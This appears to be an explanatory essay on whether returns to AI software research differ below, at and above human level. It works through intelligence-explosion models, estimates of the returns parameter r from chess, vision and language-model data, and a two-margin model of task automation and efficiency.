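# Do returns to investment in AI capability stay the same below, at and above human level?

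## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until capability is far above human level. Whether it could happen depends largely on returns, meaning how much each round of research increases capability. Many models of the process use a single number for returns, both for systems much worse than their human designers and for systems much better. The question is whether returns are the same when AI is worse than people, about as good as people, and better.

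The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's premises imply that a better machine will be built, but not how much better it will be or how hard the next improvement will be. If each successor improves by half as much as the one before, improvement never stops, but the total never exceeds twice the first gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons the intelligence explosion might not follow. New ideas may become harder to find, or self-improvement may stall for lack of an input such as human labour, computing power or data.

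The question has become practical because AI now does part of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023, then began pasting in short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 were using agents that write and edit whole files.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI's cognitive work yields when it is reinvested in improving the AI, and called this quantity returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI, or the people running it, can use its work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These produce more and better cognitive work, which can be reinvested in turn.

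He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

When applied to AI, k is the number of further units of intelligence that one extra unit produces. Suppose k stays constant and a system starts by gaining one unit.

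- If k is 0.5, the later gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The total approaches two units and stops there. Yudkowsky's name for this is an intelligence fizzle.
- If k is exactly 1, every round adds one more unit, and capability rises in a straight line.
- If k is 1.5, the gains run 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, and ten rounds add up to about 113 units. This is the explosion.

Yudkowsky placed a third case, "combustion", between fizzle and explosion, with k slightly above 1. He modeled it on the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades without running away. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom he quotes, had similarly described the central issue as whether an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That amounts to asking whether k reaches 1.

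Whether growth sustains itself depends on k, but its speed in calendar time also depends on how long each round takes. In the Chicago reactor, a small share of the neutrons came late, from the slower breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

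The value of k was not constant in Chicago either. The physicists raised it by stacking more uranium and drawing out a neutron-absorbing rod, and the reaction in the same pile went from dying away to growing. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he did not propose a constant k as a finding about AI. He described his three cases as points on a spectrum that combines several independent dimensions into one, and he asked researchers to write down whole return-on-investment curves that could be tested against history.

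### The objection that returns need not be uniform

In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 December 2022, the user beren returned to the reactor model. By then researchers had found scaling laws, regular relations between a language model's prediction error and the data and computing power used to train it. Under these laws, each equal improvement takes a larger increase in inputs than the last, which beren read as a k below 1 for scaling alone. The laws also kept nearly the same shape over many orders of magnitude. From this beren inferred that k is probably close to constant around the human level, and that a sudden jump just above it is unlikely, though possible. This inference goes far beyond the data, since none of the models studied could do the work of a human AI researcher.

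A commenter objected to the model itself and listed seven ranges of ability: very subhuman, subhuman, near human, par human, peak human, superhuman and strongly superhuman. The commenter saw "no compelling reason" to expect, before looking at evidence, that returns would follow one smooth curve across all seven, and thought each range might have its own curve, at least for some tasks.

beren largely agreed: "Returns are almost definitely not consistent across scales." A footnote to the post had already made k a function of the system's intelligence, its environment and its goals. In noughts and crosses, for instance, extra intelligence is worth nothing once a player has mastered the game. But for the risk from AI, the answer continued, what counts is the value of returns around present and near-future models, because that settles whether those models can improve themselves to superintelligence.

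That answer is right about how the process starts and less convincing about how it ends. Suppose human level lies ten units above the starting system, and k is 0.8 below that level and 1.2 above it. A first gain of one unit then leads to five units in all, so self-improvement stalls halfway, although it would have taken off above human level. Human researchers would have to get the system to that level. If the two values are swapped, the process takes off at once. But if it reaches human level with a gain of five units, the later gains are 4, 3.2, 2.56 and so on, which add up to only twenty more. The two values average 1 in both cases, so an average would hide the difference. Knowing the returns near today's models is therefore not enough to determine how far the process will go once it has begun.

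The commenter called the seven ranges "cognitive domains", but that phrase can also mean fields such as chess or biology, so it helps to separate the two meanings. A performance range is a stretch of the capability scale, while a subject area is a kind of work. Three performance ranges are enough for most purposes. At a given task, subhuman means worse than competent people, par-human means anywhere from competent people to the best, and superhuman means better than the best. Returns can differ between subject areas while staying uniform within each one, and the single-number model would then still hold for AI research. The distinction matters when research needs several skills at once. For example, an AI might be superhuman at writing code but subhuman at research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Further improvements in coding would then add less and less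 to research, and the returns curve for research as a whole would bend because of a gap between subject areas.

### Elasticity, efficiency and r

The constant k is hard to use in practice because it requires a unit of intelligence, and nobody has one. Economists instead use elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If one per cent more research staff produces half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

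Algorithmic efficiency, a measure of AI software, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with four times the chips and three times the efficiency has twelve times the effective compute.

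The debate centres on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If cumulative effort doubles and efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

The value 1 is critical for r when AI systems do the research, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. The table assumes that twice as many researchers do twice the work, and compares each doubling of efficiency with the one before it.

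| r | Research effort needed | AI researchers available | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 2 times as many | 0.71 times as long |

With r above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. With r below 1 they slow down, though they never stop.

The algebra behind this comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out as

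Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of increase, L is research labour and δ is a constant for productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. In these terms r is λ/β. When AI does all the research, L equals the stock of compute C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

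Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, and so only if r is greater than 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and growth speeds up. (Ord gives the letter r to the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is 1.1 in this example. The two numbers pass 1 together.)

An r above 1 is also a stronger condition than a k above 1. A constant k above 1, with rounds of fixed length, gives steady compounding, like interest on savings, while an r above 1 gives a growth rate that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the latter self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement" because, as METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains, some people use the older phrase for any feedback from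 AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes it from explosions that also need AI to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production.

The parameter r does not directly measure how much more intelligent each AI researcher becomes. Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", with more and more AI researchers of the same quality. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback into links: efficiency raises capability, capability speeds up the search for better algorithms, and better algorithms raise efficiency again. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates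 if this product plus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is above 1.

The total can easily cross 1, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the direct effect is 0.5, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.5, and the elasticity of algorithmic progress to capability is 0.8, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and growth slows. If the last elasticity rises to 1.2 as AI becomes a better researcher, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. METR considers the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain.

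### Smooth, constant and broken curves

A returns curve shows how much capability each further unit of research effort or compute adds at every level of the capability scale. Progress can be smooth even if r varies, so the smoothness of past progress, which people who defend a single r sometimes cite, does not show that r is constant.

On a constant-elasticity curve, one per cent more input has the same percentage effect on output everywhere, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Jones's equation is usually written with constant elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and warn that acceleration at one time does not guarantee acceleration later.

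A smooth curve has no jumps, but its elasticity can still change a lot. One example in Ord is ordinary growth towards a ceiling, Ȧ = kA − kA²/K, where K is the highest level A can reach and k is here just a growth constant. The elasticity of Ȧ to A is 0.99 at one per cent of the ceiling and zero at half the ceiling. Someone who measured only the lower stretch would report constant returns, which would be accurate for that stretch but not for higher levels of A.

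A curve with a break changes its elasticity abruptly, say from 1.2 to 0.8 at the point where AI overtakes its designers. A break is harder to forecast than a gradual bend, because a bend shows up in the data before it matters much, while a break doesn't show up until AI has reached it.

All three shapes also depend on the scale, since progress that looks steady on one reasonable measure of capability can look explosive on another.

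### Four positions

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Views on the shape of the curve range widely. The simplest is that r stays close enough to constant, from today's systems upwards, for forecasts to use a single value. Another is that returns depend on the share of research tasks AI can do, so they rise as AI takes over more of the work and stall wherever people or chips are still in short supply. Some expect returns to rise once AI is better than its human designers, and Yudkowsky drew on the history of human evolution to argue for this view. Others expect returns to fall at that point, as the easier discoveries run out and experiments, data or the limits of the task itself hold progress back.

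## The case for a single returns parameter

Forecasters who use one value of r generally assume that research gets harder at a steady rate, whether humans or AIs do it. Each improvement in AI software uses up an easier idea and leaves harder ones, and AIs would have to work through the same remaining ideas as human researchers. If that is right, the value of r estimated from past human research will still apply once AI does the work.

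Eth and Davidson rely on this step in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They treat full automation as a special case of the law that already describes AI research, with AI systems supplying the effort instead of people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this the benchmark model and includes those of Forethought and the AI Futures Project among the forecasts based on it.

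### From effort to efficiency

Dividing Jones's growth equation by A gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here, I is research effort from people or AI, and θ is a constant. With β at 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth a given team produces. With λ at 0.6, doubling the team raises growth by only about half.

Moving the A terms to one side and integrating, from a time when A was negligible, gives

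A^β = βθ × (the sum of I^λ over all past time)

Efficiency therefore depends on cumulative research effort. Suppose for simplicity that λ is 1, so that r equals 1/β. Doubling A then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

While people do the research, the time this takes depends on how fast laboratories hire. When AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, the workforce doubles along with efficiency, so each doubling takes

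2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This multiplier is below 1 only if r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems instead of one. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The full series adds up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Under the rule above, tripling the papers each time corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and multiplying them by 1.5 corresponds to about 1.7.

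An r below 1 can still produce a burst of progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The simple rule exaggerates how sharply the pace changes, because it ignores duplicated work and the need for experiments. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden correct for this by multiplying the exponent by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Their median for p is 0.3. With that value and r at 2.5, software must double between five and six times before the pace of progress doubles. With p at 1, it would need fewer than two doublings. The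 threshold stays at r = 1 whatever p is.

### Reading r off history

The equation applies to human effort as well, so anyone with records of effort and efficiency can estimate r. Suppose both have grown at steady exponential rates. The growth rate on the left of the equation is then constant, so A^(−β) I^λ must be constant too. That requires β times the growth rate of efficiency to equal λ times the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives

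r = λ/β = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort

From 1948 to 2014, for example, productivity in the US economy grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. This method is attractive where data are scarce because it does not require knowing λ and β separately.

Simple division can also be badly wrong. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, and efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so division gives an r of 2.4. They then fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements,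 allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. This gave an r of 0.83, about a third of the first figure and on the other side of 1. Simple division works well when effort rises steadily and λ is large, but for Stockfish λ was only about 0.39.

Most areas of software have no such detailed record. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and solvers for logic problems, Erdil and colleagues had only each field's average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing in each field. They began with a deliberately vague prior for r, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single rate.

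In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, measuring effort by published papers. Their central estimate was higher than those for vision or reinforcement learning, and the whole 90 per cent interval was above 1.

They also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models threefold. On the logarithmic scale that growth models use, these are rates of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15. Dividing the efficiency growth rate of 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

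| Area | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | publishing authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | publishing authors |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | publishing authors |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | publishing authors |
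| Language models, from papers | higher than vision | 90% interval above 1 | published papers |
| Language models, from OpenAI | about 0.96 | no range | staff and compute |

The language-model rows come from Ho and Whitfill. The other rows come from Erdil and colleagues, whose ranges for the four areas after chess are 90 per cent probability intervals.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The two results for language models fall on opposite sides of 1, although they describe the same technology. Ho and Whitfill point out that both measures of effort leave out ideas from elsewhere. Modern language models, for instance, use "residual connections", which came from work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

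The measures of efficiency also differ. The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the data needed. Neither measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, which is the quantity in the feedback argument. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns against reading too much into whether these estimates exceed 1. It also gives the chess estimate the most weight, because its data are the best.

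### From the record to a forecast

Historical estimates of r do not apply directly to a software intelligence explosion, in which the AIs doing the research get smarter while the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden therefore start with the estimate for computer vision, which they consider the best evidence, and adjust it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
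|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI research is fully automated | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

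If a new method halves the compute needed for training, a laboratory can use the saving to train a model with twice the effective compute. That model is a more capable researcher, and Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as this improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They use 2, assuming that extra effective compute keeps improving capability as it has in recent years.

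The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden think the difference may reflect easy discoveries that became available each time researchers got bigger computers.

The final r is sensitive to these choices. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for capability, with everything else unchanged, gives about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. The starting estimate matters even more. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate would give about 0.7, although not all of them suit a chess program.

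Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the specific numbers. Their probability distribution for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with about 60 per cent of the probability above 1. Their simulations give roughly a 60 per cent chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress at least ten. In these simulations r declines gradually as software approaches a ceiling. The model makes no separate change to r when AI surpasses its designers, so a single returns curve covers systems below and above human level.

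They also checked how much of the result comes from converting capability into numbers of researchers. Counting only improvements in the cost of running models, they put r between 1 and 2. But this range leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together remove about 70 per cent of the main estimate. Including them would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on how much better research gets as AI becomes more capable.

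Eth and Davidson had earlier reached a similar position with less detailed reasoning. They guessed that r is now between 1 and 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of hardware.

Ho and Whitfill make a larger deduction for hardware. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, a one per cent rise in the number of AI researchers raises total input by only a third of one per cent. The relevant r is then a third of the measured r, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The right deduction depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024, and their two versions of the model gave conflicting results.

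### Why modellers keep r constant

Despite this uncertainty about the value of r, Eth and Davidson defend the assumption that it stays the same, partly by considering how discoveries add up. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so finding more ideas at a steady rate takes ever more work. Each idea also tends to improve software by a percentage, such as making it 10 per cent faster, and not by a fixed amount. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative work should solve roughly the same number of further problems and so multiply efficiency by about the same factor.

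Many technologies have behaved this way. In aerospace, shipbuilding and construction, the cost of each unit has tended to fall by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubled. Transistors and solar panels followed this pattern for decades, over several orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that production isn't research, but spending on research into both technologies also grew exponentially. Similarly, in the wider economy, income per person grew at a roughly constant rate over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

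Steady growth in both efficiency and research effort is better evidence for a constant r than steady progress alone, since r is the ratio of their growth rates. But it is weak evidence for the underlying equation. In the US data, research effort and productivity rise so closely together that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. For language models, Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate of software progress "quite weak", and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models.

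The shortage of data is a reason to keep the model simple. Jones's equation has three unknowns, λ, β and θ, and estimating them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, or more if the data are noisy. For most areas of software, the available data give only one average growth rate. A model with separate values of r for subhuman, par-human and superhuman AI would have more unknowns, and existing data could not determine them. A modeller can therefore use one value without believing that r is constant.

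A constant r can also be a good local approximation. Over a short enough stretch, almost any smooth returns curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, so the r of today's systems should describe the next few doublings fairly well. That may be enough to tell whether progress will speed up soon after AI takes over research.

But the forecasts go much further than a few doublings. Davidson and Houlden allow for software to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, or about 20 to 53 doublings. Ho and Whitfill object that Jones wrote his model for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation also implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, although some experiments take time and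 some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Two paths with the same total

The assumption can matter a lot over a longer stretch. For example, suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r stays at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 75 months. Suppose instead that r is 2 for the first five doublings and 0.7 for the next five. The first five then take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and the next five lengthen to 4, 5.4, 7.3, 9.8 and 13.2 months. All ten take about 74 months.

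| | Constant path | Switching path |
|---|---|---|
| Value of r | 1.2 throughout | 2, then 0.7 |
| Time for ten doublings | 75 months | 74 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4.2 months | 13.2 months |
| Time for the next ten doublings | 24 months | about 80 years |

The two histories have almost the same average growth rate but lead to opposite forecasts. Progress on the constant path is still accelerating, and the equation reaches infinite efficiency less than three years after the tenth doubling, whereas progress on the switching path has been slowing since the sixth. An analyst who knew only that efficiency had doubled ten times in about six years would have no reason to prefer either forecast.

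An analyst with a date for every doubling could see the change of direction at the sixth doubling and would have strong evidence of it by the eighth. Such a record exists for Stockfish, but the estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models use a single average rate, so they could not show such a change even if one had already happened. Even a detailed record could not reveal a break at human level before AI reached that level.

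### Estimates from human research

The main weakness of the single-parameter case is that every estimate of r comes from research by people. Human developers proposed the changes to Stockfish, even though it plays far better than any of them. People also wrote the papers on vision and language models, and the OpenAI figures count human staff. These records cover periods when the number of researchers grew while their ability changed comparatively little.

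In an intelligence explosion, the researchers would also become more able, but Jones's equation has only one quantity for research effort. It can include ability only by counting a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Davidson and Houlden rely on the same conversion when they raise their estimate from 1.4 to 2.8, their largest upward adjustment.

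According to Ho and Whitfill, properly accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise it. But if intelligence is also what research produces, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. The number of additional researchers needed to match a given gain in ability might also be different for AI systems that are better than every human researcher. Human records cannot rule this out, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI has replaced every human researcher in the company.

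## The case that returns change as AI takes over research tasks

Until AI replaces every human researcher, people and AI systems share the work of AI research, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system may do some of these tasks well and others not at all. How much an improvement in AI speeds up research therefore depends on which tasks AI can do, and this changes as AI improves from below human level to human level.

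Economists had met the same problem in studying whole economies. Chris Tonetti and Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the single-parameter forecasts, attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to a summary from Princeton (2026). Automation moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. But it can create bottlenecks and leave less capital for each task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a research field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If any of these changes as AI improves, returns can change too.

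### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies this approach to AI research and divides AI progress into two margins. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is the output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Compute here means the chips that run AI researchers, not those that train new models or run experiments.

The starting point is Jones's equation, with R for research output:

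Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

In the single-parameter forecasts, R is a number of researchers. In Tadepalli's model it combines the output of many different tasks. If ℓ is the human labour and z the compute that a laboratory assigns to a task, output on that task is

- ℓ + νz if AI can do it
- ℓ if only people can do it.

How these outputs combine depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ between 0 and 1, so extra coding can only partly make up for a shortage of good experimental designs.

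Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers and AI labour X, equal to its compute multiplied by ν, and divides both among tasks in the best way. Its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds while α is below X/(L+X). Above that share, AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with automated tasks, and output is L + X.

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L). The table gives the research output, measured in researchers, of a laboratory with 100 human researchers.

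| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

With half the tasks automated, ten times as much AI labour raises research output by only 9 per cent, because people still do the other half. With AI labour of 1,000, raising automation from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Large gains require both more AI labour and more automation.

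### Why the slower margin governs

To turn this into a theory of growth, Tadepalli links both margins to the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c A^η

A one per cent rise in A shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ per cent and raises efficiency by η per cent. Each margin has its own returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The limit in the table's last column is the most research the laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour. Capability returns are the number of times that limit doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

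A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Research output cannot exceed total labour, L + X, or the limit set by human-only tasks, L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). In the long run it follows whichever limit rises more slowly, so the lower return determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

If efficiency returns are 2 and capability returns are 0.8, AI becomes enormously productive at the tasks it can do, but the shrinking set of tasks that only humans can do still slows research. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

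If the two numbers are swapped, AI can do more and more of the work, but there are never enough AI researchers to do it. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's economy. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size, and because ideas get harder to find, it cannot sustain even exponential growth.

### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates, as earlier forecasters had done for r. On a logarithmic scale, research staff at leading laboratories has grown by about 0.86 a year, and efficiency by an estimated 0.92. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives efficiency returns of about 1.07.

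The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different measurements. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17, based on the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The rest goes to three estimates based on training, which are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of compute. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using the first measurement alone and about 0.1 using only the lowest.

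Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50 per cent probability. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

Tadepalli converts task length into the share of work automated by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is then the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Tadepalli assumes that this share follows a Pareto distribution above a certain length, so the share of hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31,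 and 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

For example, if people do half the work when the horizon is 8 hours, they do 20 per cent at 16 hours, 8 per cent at 32 hours and 3 per cent at 64 hours.

The data behind the 60 per cent figure are thin. Tadepalli used 96 software and research tasks that METR had timed people on, but fitted only the 15 that took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour gives a k of 0.52, which means each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. A set of real issues from open-source software projects gives a k of 1.87, or 73 per cent. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. A six-month research project may be hard for AI for reasons other than its length.

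The capability returns follow from

k × s × (growth of the time horizon) / ((1−σ) × growth of research staff)

Here s is the share of horizon growth that came from better software, about 0.46. The rest came from more training compute. The horizon's growth rate is 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from models of AI and economic growth. The result is 3.45. If k were 0.52 and everything else stayed the same, the result would still be about 1.4.

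Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws, but Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

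### Constant elasticities and changing returns

Tadepalli's model replaces one constant elasticity with two, μ and η, but both are still the same at every level of technology, including human level.

Total returns still change, because the weights on the two margins shift over time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI labour of 1,000, AI can do half the tasks, and σ is 0.5. With Tadepalli's growth rates, capability returns are about 2.7. Total returns start at about 2.3, because human-only tasks are the main obstacle and AI is taking them over quickly. They fall to about 1.4 when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and to about 1.1 at 99 per cent, when almost everything depends on efficiency. A forecaster who measured 2.3 when AI could do half the tasks and held it constant would expect far more acceleration than the model produces.

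Returns can also rise as AI labour grows. If AI labour starts at a tenth of the size of the human workforce instead of ten times its size, total returns start at about 0.1, because making a small part of the workforce more productive hardly affects the whole. They then rise towards 1.07.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. In their model, discoveries in one field raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. That result depends on a growing economy as well as better software, so it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

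Tadepalli's estimates partly support the reply. With capability returns of 3.45, human-only tasks are disappearing more than fast enough. The model never reaches full automation, but if AI did take over the last human tasks, only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition holds in 56 per cent of draws, while both conditions hold in 49 per cent. Automating the last tasks would therefore make only a modest difference, and the cost of running AI would matter much more.

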